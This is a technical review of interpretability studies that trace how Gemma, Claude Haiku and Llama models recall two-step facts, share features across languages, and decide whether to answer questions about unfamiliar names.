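Lin's results fit two parallel routes better than the chain he describes, which runs from Dallas to Texas to "capital" to Austin. If "capital" depended on Texas, suppressing Texas would have disabled "capital" too, and there would have been no particular reason to expect the model to name a capital. The prompt's word order also rules out a literal chain, because "capital" comes before "Dallas" and can't receive information from it.

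Haiku gave almost the same answers. It answered "Texas" when "capital" was suppressed, and it ranked Albany narrowly ahead of Sacramento when Dallas was suppressed. Albany may be something of a default when a model is about to name a state capital but has no information about which state.

In another test, Lin added a California feature that wasn't in the graph, and the answer changed to Sacramento. He doesn't mention suppressing Texas in that run, so California features alone may be enough to change the answer. Hanna and colleagues combined the two interventions and can't separate their effects. But Lin gives no probabilities or steering strengths, so it isn't clear how strongly he had to steer the model. He calls the two suppression results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof.

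### How much of the answer goes through Texas

The interventions show that Gemma's state features can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on them versus the shortcut.

The size of the multipliers is a problem. A transcoder feature is never negative when the model runs normally, so setting a Texas feature to −4 times its usual value does more than remove its contribution. It also pushes the model away from Texas, which the feature never does by itself. An intervention this strong can flip the answer even if the Texas features normally contribute little.

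As an invented example, suppose the logit of "Austin" is normally 4 points above that of "Sacramento", with 3 points coming from the Texas features and 1 from the shortcut. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 turns their 3 points into −12, which puts Sacramento ahead by 11. If the Texas features instead contribute 1 point and the shortcut 3, the same intervention turns the 1 point into −4, and Sacramento is still ahead by 1. The answer flips in both cases, even though the shortcut contributed most of Austin's lead in the second. Setting the Texas features to zero would distinguish the two, because Austin's lead would fall to 1 point in the first case and to 3 in the second.

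The published probabilities allow a rough version of this calculation for the real model, because the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Austin's logit was at least 2.5 above Sacramento's before the swap and about 1.2 below it afterwards, a total change of at least 3.7. If effects were proportional to activations, changing the Texas features from 1 to −4 times their normal value would remove five times their usual contribution, and the California features would account for any remaining change. The Texas features' usual contribution would then be at most about 30% of Austin's original lead.

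I wouldn't read much into that figure. Effects are unlikely to stay proportional under such a large change, since each layer rescales its input and features switch off at zero. Features not labelled "Texas" may also carry some of the information. Still, the calculation doesn't support the natural assumption that most of the answer goes through Texas.

A better experiment would reduce the Texas features gradually from their normal value to zero and record the logit of "Austin" at each step. However, a small drop could still understate how much the features normally contribute. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often changes the prediction very little, possibly because other parts of the model compensate.

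The shortcut is harder to isolate because it is an edge, and circuit-tracer's interventions change features. Removing the word "Dallas" would also cut off the input to the Texas features. A possible test would be to run the Oakland prompt, switch off the California features, and set the Texas features at the city's position to their values from the Dallas prompt. If "Austin" then came close to its usual probability, the Texas route at normal strength would be enough to produce the answer. If the probability fell well short, the rest would have to come from the shortcut or from unlabelled Texas features. Circuit-tracer already supports this test because users can set features on any prompt without first building a graph.

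### How Gemma compares with Claude

Gemma uses Texas as an intermediate step, as Haiku does, and its graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the suppression tests, both models can still name a capital when the state is suppressed, and can still name the state when "capital" is suppressed. This is a fairly close replication of the basic finding in a model that anyone can download.

The results for Gemma and Haiku differ mostly in degree. Gemma gives the correct answer, Austin, a probability of 44%, compared with 98% for Haiku. The swap makes Sacramento the most likely answer in both models, but its probability is about 97% in Haiku and less than a third in Gemma, where Austin is still the third most likely answer.

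Gemma's swap also used larger multipliers, −4 and 10 instead of −2 and 2. The two sets of multipliers aren't comparable, so they don't show that Gemma's state features have less influence on the answer. Each multiplier is relative to a feature's normal activation, and the intervention's total strength also depends on how many features are in the group and which layers it covers. Haiku's CLT had 12 times as many features as the larger of Gemma's two CLTs, so it could have captured more of what the model represents about Texas. Hanna and colleagues also report only one combination of multipliers, so weaker ones might also have worked.

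The evidence for Haiku is also broader. Its swap worked with five places, two of them US states, while the published Gemma tests cover only California. Those tests don't show whether Gemma handles other states the same way, particularly those whose capitals it knows less well.

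## Michael Jordan's sport: the same fact in English and Spanish

A model that can complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in English can often complete the Spanish version too. It might have learned the English and Spanish sentences separately, or it might store the fact once in a language-independent form and then produce "basketball" or "baloncesto" depending on the language. If it stores the fact once, the same basketball features should be active in both languages, and other features should determine the language of the answer.

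### The results from Anthropic's models

The English graph comes from the 18-layer research model, in which Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths from the words "plays" and "sport" and from Jordan's name. Their supernode for the name includes features that respond to "Michael", a layer 1 feature that already responds to the full name "Michael Jordan", and features for other celebrities. Suppressing the basketball features on the path from the name had a large effect on the "basketball" logit. Since the prompt was in English, the graph can't show whether the same basketball features would work in Spanish.

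The evidence about language comes from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a different task. Anthropic asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same core features for smallness and opposites led to features for largeness. In a detailed comparison of English, French and Chinese prompts, 20 of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so some features are active in every language but matter much more to the answer in one than in another.

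The researchers then changed the operation, the word and the language one at a time:

- Replacing "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in the language of the prompt. This took six times the synonym features' normal activation, although the answer began to change at about four times in every language.
- Replacing features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
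- Replacing the features that identify the language of the text produced the original answer in another language.

However, the shared features for largeness promoted the English word more directly than its French or Chinese equivalents, which relied more on features for saying a word in a particular language. The researchers concluded that English is Haiku's default output language.

To find out how common shared features are, the researchers also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated

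J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of features active anywhere in the two versions. This ratio, called the Jaccard index, is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. Anthropic puts Haiku's proportion of shared features at more than twice the smaller model's. That is a comparison of only two models, each with its own transcoder, so the transcoders could account for some of the difference.

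### Gemma's graph for the Spanish prompt

Hanna and colleagues used the Gemma Scope PLTs to test whether Gemma 2 2B separates concept from language, with the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph they link to has 29 pinned feature nodes in four supernodes. The table gives the nodes' layers at each token.

| Supernode | At "Jordan" | At "juega" | At "al" |
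|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1, 4, 7, 21 | – | 18, 21 |
| Play | – | 6, 15 | 15, 16, 18 |
| Sports | – | – | 19 (two), 20, 21, 23 |
| Spanish / non-English text | – | – | 17, 20, 21, 22 (two), 23, 24 (four), 25 (three) |

The layout resembles the English graph from the 18-layer model. Information about basketball starts at the name, information about playing starts at the verb, and both are present at the last token, where the model predicts the sport. If the labels are right, Gemma begins to associate the name with basketball by layer 1.

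All 13 Spanish features are at the last token, in layer 17 or later. In Haiku, the researchers replaced language features in the first few layers. Gemma's Spanish supernode is therefore probably closer to the final stage, where the model turns an idea into a Spanish word, than to the stage where it recognises the prompt's language. Its label also suggests that some of the features respond to other foreign languages.

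In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) describe both stages in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Using circuit-tracer, they found that a few late features largely determined the output language. These features were active on many of the tokens in their language and received information about that language from token embeddings and early features. Gemma may work similarly, in which case the pinned graph mainly shows the second stage.

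Hanna and colleagues use the English prompt in their code examples, but their published Gemma study doesn't report which features the English and Spanish graphs share. The Spanish graph has separate features for the sport and the language, but that doesn't establish that Gemma uses the same basketball features in English.

### What changed when the Spanish features were suppressed

Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values at every position after the opening marker. They kept the features suppressed while the model wrote a continuation.

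| Condition | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Normal | "baloncesto en la NBA" ("basketball in the NBA") |
| Spanish features at −2× | "basket for the Boston Celtics" |

The text still referred to basketball, since the Celtics are a basketball team, but it switched to English. The switch may not have been immediate, because "basket" is an informal Spanish word for the sport and English speakers rarely use it that way. The first clearly English word is "for".

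The content changed too, and the new statement is false. Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls and the Washington Wizards, never for the Celtics. It's unclear whether the intervention caused the mistake, because the normal continuation doesn't name a team. Gemma might get Jordan's team wrong without any intervention. To find out, someone could sample many continuations of the English and Spanish prompts, with and without the intervention, and count the wrong teams. If errors were much more common with the intervention, the Spanish features might represent more than language, or the negative values might be disrupting the model generally.

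The sport's survival is also less informative than it looks, because features in layer 17 or later can't affect the basketball features at "Jordan" in layers 1, 4 and 7, whether or not those earlier features are specific to Spanish. A stronger test would leave the Spanish features alone and replace the basketball features with tennis features from an English prompt. If Gemma then answered "tenis", a concept taken from English would have produced a Spanish word. This would be equivalent to replacing "small" with "hot" in Haiku.

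If English is Gemma's default, the switch to English is also the easiest language change to produce, since suppressing Spanish features may leave the model with its default. Harrasse and colleagues found some evidence of such a default in their own models and in Llama 3.2 1B, where the dominant language had fewer features that were active on a large share of tokens. Adding French features while suppressing the Spanish ones would test whether researchers can choose the language. When Harrasse and colleagues made this kind of swap in their own models, the right word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking, but moving it to the top usually required further changes or a search for the right strength.

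### The French opposite of "petit"

In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues also show a Gemma 2 2B graph for Anthropic's original task. The prompt, 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', asks for the opposite of "small" in French, and the expected answer is "grand".

This prompt allows a more thorough test than the one about Jordan. It states both the relation and the word to apply it to, so researchers can change either of them, or the language, and predict a different answer each time. Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss the graph or report any interventions on it, so the prompt isn't yet evidence that the three parts are separate, but others can study it in Gemma. The tutorial notebook from Hanna and colleagues, which replicates findings from Haiku, would be a convenient starting point for trying the three swaps.

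The graph may also lack an important step because it freezes attention patterns. In Haiku, the "opposite" features acted on the "large" features partly by changing those patterns. A weak edge between "opposite" and "large" in Gemma's graph wouldn't show that the connection is weak in the model. An intervention on the "opposite" features could miss the same effect unless it lets attention patterns change.

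### Whether larger open models share more features

The Gemma results reproduce the separation of concept and language on one Spanish prompt, with one reported intervention. They can't test the finding that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. Testing that would require the same measurement on many texts in models of different sizes. Nobody appears to have published results from Anthropic's measure for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

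Harrasse and colleagues come closest for Llama 3.2 1B. For each CLT feature f, they counted the text sequences that activated it in each of five languages and calculated

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l

where p_l is language l's share of those sequences. They rescaled the result so that 0 means a feature is active in one language only and 1 means it is equally active in all five. The scores were low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again near the output, as with the overlap in Haiku. The pattern was absent from their four-layer models, which suggests that a model must reach some minimum size or depth to develop it. However, a feature can be active equally often in five languages without being active on translations of the same sentence, so this score doesn't replace Anthropic's measure.

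Research on Gemma 2 2B has looked more at how languages differ than at what they share. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared translated sentences in ten languages and found that most languages had one feature in layer 20 that was far more specific to them than a random feature. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied representations shared across languages, but for grammar rather than facts, and in the larger Llama-3-8B.

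Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, applied almost the same measure as Anthropic to Gemma 3 27B, using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Karne compared the features active at the last token of 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The Jaccard index between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase averaged 0.39 across layers, with a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within English already reduced the index to 0.63, so a large part of the gap between 0.39 and 1 comes from rewording rather than the change of language.

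The same general pattern appeared in Gemma 3 1B and 12B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Karne included the smaller Gemma models to check that the pattern wasn't specific to one size, not to test whether overlap increases with size.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) compares five models on school maths problems in six languages. Its autoencoders keep 128 features active at a time. The table shows the average number of these features that were the same when a model solved the same problem in two languages. The ranges cover the layers tested.

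| Model | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% |

These figures don't show a simple relationship with model size. Gemma and Llama differ greatly despite their similar parameter counts, and the larger Qwen model doesn't share more than the smaller one. Gemma's figure is misleading as a measure of shared meaning, because about 90% of its features are the same even when the problems are different. The models also wrote their own solutions in each language, so the texts weren't translations of each other. Bogdanov and Huang suggest Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B for future work.

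Even a high overlap in features doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses the same computation in each language. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Buntine (2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, they found more than 20 features that were frequently active in every combination of languages used in the search, but amplifying or suppressing nearly all of these features had small or inconsistent effects. Only one feature per model reliably improved translations when amplified and made them worse when suppressed, across 23 language settings.

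A proper test of the scale finding would therefore combine Anthropic's measure with interventions on the shared features. Gemma 3 is the obvious choice because it has published transcoders for models of very different sizes. Karne has already run the same procedure on three of these sizes. An easy first step would be to compare the overlap across those three, measuring each against its own baseline of unrelated sentences.

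## State capitals in Llama models

The first release of circuit-tracer also supported Llama 3.2 1B, so researchers could have used it to check whether Gemma's route to "Austin" is typical of small models, but very little of that work exists. Anthropic's announcement of the release mentioned studies of multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in the two models, without separating the results by model. The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a notebook of demonstration graphs for Llama 3.2 1B. These annotated examples are for users to explore and can't show how reliably the model recalls facts.

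Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of two-step facts in Llama 3.2 1B. The joint report of August 2025 describes a finding specific to this model, but it concerns grammatical features that mark clause boundaries. Other researchers have studied how the model represents calendar years.

The main evidence on Llama comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traced 50 two-step questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Stanford University. They used the model's own neurons as the nodes of the graph, so they didn't need a transcoder.

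### Which neurons to trace

The usual objections to tracing neurons are that each one responds to many unrelated concepts and that too many are active at once. Arora and colleagues think that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, partly by measuring them at the wrong point. A Llama MLP computes its output y from its input x in two steps:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

y = W_down h

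The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. The entries of h are the neurons' activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in each of its 32 layers.

Earlier work often treated the entries of y as the "neurons" when comparing neurons with learned features. But each entry of y is a mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and nothing in the model's design favors it having a meaning of its own. In contrast, the model applies SiLU and the multiplication to each entry of h separately, which favors keeping different information in different entries during training.

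Tracing h also removes the error nodes, because the neurons add up to the MLP's output exactly.

Unlike transcoder features, these neurons can have negative activations, and a neuron's positive and negative activations often occur on different kinds of text. L23/N8079- refers to neuron 8079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative.

### How RelP scores a neuron

RelP, short for relevance patching, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. The model first runs normally. RelP then changes how gradients flow backwards through it, by treating several quantities as constants:

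- the attention patterns
- the factors by which each layer rescales its input
- the number between 0 and 1 in SiLU

Circuit-tracer also freezes the first two. With the third one frozen, each neuron's activation is a product h = s·g·u, where s is a constant and g and u are the neuron's entries in W_gate x and W_up x. Multiplying g and u by their gradients gives s·g·u each, which counts h twice. RelP therefore applies a "half rule", which halves the gradient at every such product so that the contributions add up to h. Splitting the credit equally between the two factors is a convention.

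The score of a neuron v with activation a_v is then

score(v) = a_v · ∂m/∂a_v

where m is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of m. As an invented example, suppose the five logits add up to 90, which puts the threshold at 0.45. A neuron with an activation of −2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6 and stays in the graph.

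The choice of m affects which neurons appear. Circuit-tracer weights output tokens by their probability, but this method weights all five candidates equally. If several of the five are capitals, a neuron that promotes capitals in general will score higher than one that promotes only "Austin" by the same amount. It is also unclear whether the method keeps neurons that push the candidates down. Arora and colleagues describe the threshold as applying to absolute scores, which would keep them, but their formula has no absolute value and would drop them. Anyone repeating the study would need to check the published code.

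To compute the edges, RelP also blocks gradients through the MLPs between two neurons, leaving only the direct effect of one on the other. The researchers then scale each edge by the target neuron's score, so the edge's weight reflects how much of the output depends on that connection.

### The claim that neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features

Arora and colleagues claim that a circuit made of neurons can be as small as one made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. They tested this on subject-verb agreement rather than factual recall, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rather than the chat version. For example, the model had to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural examples for finding the circuit and 40 more for evaluating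 it.

The researchers ranked the neurons by score, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

Here m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. The subscripts stand for the circuit alone (C), the full model (M) and the model with every candidate neuron set to its average (∅). A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages, and the score should then be 0. Arora and colleagues call this second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph, for which higher is better.

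The first comparison used integrated gradients, an older scoring method that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Circuits made from entries of h were about 100 times smaller than those made from entries of y, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP eliminated this remaining difference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

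Neurons also came close to SAE features in the same test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so the Llama result is less likely to depend on one poor set of autoencoders. The researchers suggest that gated MLPs, which multiply g and u, may let a model represent more concepts while keeping few neurons important at a time, but they didn't test this explanation.

The result answers the objection that too many neurons are active, because most active neurons matter little for a given output. It is less convincing on the objection about unrelated concepts, because a small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to interpret. For example, one important neuron in the grammar circuit, L19/N12056-, has an automatic label about "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to read its example texts to find that it responds to plural subjects in English.

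The comparison also leaves out transcoders, so it doesn't establish that neurons match the features in the Haiku and Gemma graphs. And a grammar test with two possible answers doesn't show how many neurons a model needs to recall a fact.

### The Texas circuit

For the question about the state containing Dallas, RelP found 257 neurons above the threshold. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into the six groups in the table. The descriptions came from an earlier Transluce project, in which one language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions per neuron and another tested how well each predicted the neuron's activations.

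| Group | Layers of its neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | L19/N2520-: Washington, D.C. |
| State | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 (two) | L19/N4478+: statehood |
| Dallas | 0, 5 | L0/N12136-: mainly Houston |
| Texas | 6, 21 | L6/N10965- |
| Say a capital | 17, 21, 23 (two) | L23/N8079-: "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 (two) | L30/N8371+: words ending in "un" |

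The "state" group responds to the word "state" or the general idea of a state. The "Texas" group contains the intermediate fact that makes this a two-step question.

These are the same six groups as in Haiku's graph. Arora and colleagues find this striking, since both the model and the units are different. I think the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they already knew the Haiku groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold. The boundary between the first two steps is also blurred. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mostly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so both could arguably belong to the "Texas" group.

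The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 or 4, and published a selection of the results. Every group except "state" could change the top answer in a way that fitted its label. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named capitals, but of other states. Random damage to the model would probably not produce that pattern.

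The negative multipliers are hard to interpret for neurons, though for a different reason than for transcoder features. A neuron's activation can be negative in normal use, but the neuron may then be responding to something else. Multiplying the activation by −2 can therefore remove one meaning and add another. Setting it to zero avoids this problem.

### One neuron across 50 questions

The 50 questions follow the same pattern as the one about Dallas and are formatted for a chat model. The researchers traced all 50 but steered the six groups only on the Texas question, so there are no success rates over the full set for suppressing the city, the state or any other group.

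They report only one intervention across all 50 questions. It changes a single neuron, L23/N8079-, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. In "a majority of examples", at least one multiplier changed the top answer from the capital to the state. They don't give an exact count, so this could have happened for anywhere from 26 to all 50 questions.

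The effect is still remarkable for one neuron out of nearly 459,000, and it didn't require a negative multiplier. Haiku and Gemma made the same mistake when researchers suppressed their "capital" features.

The test shows that Llama can usually work out which state contains the city, but not that it normally uses the state to find the capital. Without the request for a capital, the task is close to a one-step question about which state Dallas is in, and the model might retrieve "Texas" to answer it even if it usually went straight from Dallas to Austin. A better test of the two-step route would replace the state neurons on each question with those from another question and count how often the answer changed to the matching capital. Nobody appears to have done this for the 50 questions.

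On the questions where changing the neuron didn't change the answer, the other neurons in the "say a capital" group could have compensated, or the model might not have had the state available. Without a breakdown by question, we can't tell these cases apart.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* raised a more general objection to a similar neuron-level test with Dallas and San Francisco. The commenter pointed out that researchers could expect to find a few neurons with a large effect even in a random set if they ranked them by gradient, and asked for a specific and surprising claim about what one neuron does. The result for L23/N8079- comes close to providing one, because the neuron's label predicts the kind of mistake and the test covers many questions. A control would make the result stronger, such as steering neurons with equally high scores but unrelated labels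 and checking that they produce the state less often.

The post's author replied that the ranking was based on the gradient times the difference in activation between two nearly identical prompts. This filters out neurons that have a large effect but behave the same way whichever city the prompt names. Arora and colleagues used such paired prompts in their main grammar test. For the capitals, they scored each question on its own, so neurons that behave the same way on every prompt could pass the threshold. They also excluded 12 neurons from the circuits by hand.

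### How Llama compares with Claude and Gemma

The table compares the published results for the Dallas question.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | CLT features | PLT features | Neurons |
| "Texas" group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressing "state" | Little effect | Not reported | Top answer unchanged |
| Swapping in another place | Five places | California | Not reported |
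| Direct route from Dallas to Austin | Found | Found | Not reported |

The intermediate step appears in all three models, and Lindsey and colleagues also found that the "state" features mattered little in Haiku. These results agree across different types of node. If the Texas step came from how transcoders divide up a model's activity, it would be unlikely to appear among neurons that were not trained to be interpretable.

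The study doesn't report how many of the graphs for the 50 questions contain recognisable neurons for the right state, so readers can't tell how common the two-step route is. It also doesn't give Llama's normal accuracy on the questions or the share of each answer that comes through a shortcut path. With accuracy figures, researchers could compare the graphs for correct and incorrect answers to see whether the errors begin with the wrong state or with the wrong capital of the right state.

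Finding the relevant neurons by hand for every state would take a long time, which is one reason to automate the grouping. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the same set of questions.

It is hard to say why the graphs differ where they do. For example, the Haiku and Llama graphs have a group for Dallas, while the pinned Gemma graph has only the input token. Llama 3.1 8B has about three times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B and may represent cities in more detail. Its chat training could also matter, since the Gemma model was trained only to continue text. But the difference could equally come from using neurons instead of transcoder features, or from which nodes the researchers chose to display.

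Separating these explanations would mean changing one thing at a time. Tracing the 50 questions through the neurons of both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B would isolate the effect of chat training. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers could trace one model with PLTs, a CLT and neurons. Llama 3.2 1B would be a good candidate if it can answer enough of the questions, because both kinds of transcoder already exist for it.

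## Wrong answers: unknown names and failed two-step questions

The graphs described so far mostly explain right answers. A model can also guess at a fact it never learned, or fail to combine two facts it did learn. Anthropic traced the guessing in Haiku and found a mechanism that normally prevents it. Other researchers have found parts of that mechanism in Gemma and Llama, mostly with other methods.

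### Why Haiku declines to answer about Michael Batkin

Haiku has no information about a sports figure named Michael Batkin. When Anthropic's researchers gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". Training on ordinary text encourages this kind of guess because such a sentence usually ends with a sport. In a chat, Haiku replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Anthropic had trained it to avoid guessing in that setting.

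The researchers traced the first token of the apology. Sports features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond generally to the chat format activate this group, so the signal to decline appears to be on by default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this signal, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

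When the question names Michael Jordan, features for the famous name activate "known name" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, which lets Haiku answer "basketball". When the researchers boosted the known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting "known answer" on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

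Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question didn't make Haiku decline, although the graph suggests it might. The interventions also needed values well above the features' normal activations, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism does suggest how Haiku can still invent an answer, since known-name features respond to a familiar name whether or not the model has the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. When Haiku was asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and it declined. Activating them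 made it invent a paper for him too.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported known-name and unknown-name features in open models in *Do I Know This Entity?*, four months before Anthropic's paper. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, and they didn't build attribution graphs. They sorted names by what the model knew and looked for features that were active on only one group.

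The names came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

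s_known = f_known − f_unknown

Here f_known and f_unknown are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every known name and no unknown ones. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown-name features. To find features that work for any type of name, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

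The best features were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores stopped rising at about layer 9. The top pair in that model distinguished "Michael Jordan" from the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B and found the same general pattern. They also tested the top features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

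| Share of songs that activate the feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in Gemma the unknown-name feature still fails to activate on nearly half the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

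Unknown names also tend to contain improbable tokens, so the features might only measure how predictable the text is. The researchers checked this by comparing the features' activations with the probability the model had assigned to each token in ordinary web text. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-name feature and zero for the unknown-name feature, far too low for predictability to be the whole explanation.

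### What happens when researchers boost these features

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base models, which developers train only to continue text, and then tested them in the chat versions. For each type of name, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, while adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often than usual. Changing the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals.

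The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, boosting the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals.

The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to, and increasing the steering strength didn't always make a refusal more likely. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B invented an answer, Berlin, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, described him as a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600.

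Boosting the unknown-name feature also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Anthropic's comparable test on Haiku failed, but the two studies used different kinds of features and different strengths, so the models may not differ here. The Gemma results don't establish whether Gemma's signal to decline is on by default, as Haiku's appears to be.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention) in layers 18 and 20 copy information about a name to the last position. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the unknown-name feature on a known name, the heads attended less to it. But in Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

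A standard attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it wouldn't show an unknown-name feature stopping attention from fetching a fact.

### Errors about familiar names

The Karpathy mistake differs from the Batkin one because the model has learned something about the subject. Training a model to decline seems to work less well in such cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. A model trained to decline using 1,000 examples without such associations declined only 28% of new questions where the wrong answer did draw on them. The rate was 33% in the paper's other training set-up.

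A model may have some internal sign that its answer is wrong even when it doesn't decline. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features of an older chat model, Gemma 2B, just before it gave right and wrong answers. One feature in layer 13, typically active on text about undisclosed information, separated the two with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It would still misclassify many individual answers.

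The overall shape of an attribution graph seems less informative. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared transcoder graphs for 50 correct and 100 invented answers from the chat version of Gemma 3 4B on a benchmark of images and text. The paths behind invented answers covered slightly shorter distances between tokens and depended slightly more on a single feature. These differences are probably too small to identify an individual wrong answer.

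### Why a base model may have only half the mechanism

The closest open-model counterpart to Anthropic's experiment is a forum post that compares known and unknown names in English and Arabic, using circuit-tracer and the Gemma Scope transcoders. The author traced the Jordan and Batkin sentences in Gemma 2 2B and put both graphs on Neuronpedia. The author used unfinished sentences as prompts because the base model tends to follow a question mark with a line break.

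| Name in the sentence | Most likely sport | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | basketball | 72.8% |
| Batkin | golf | 12.1% |

Gemma's low probability for "golf" shows that it had no strong preference, but someone who saw only the answer wouldn't know that. The result resembles Haiku's "pickleball", which also came from a prompt without chat formatting. A graph of "golf" can help explain the guess, but it can't show how refusal works because Gemma didn't refuse. Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph for Gemma or Llama that shows the full mechanism, in which known-name features suppress "can't answer" features.

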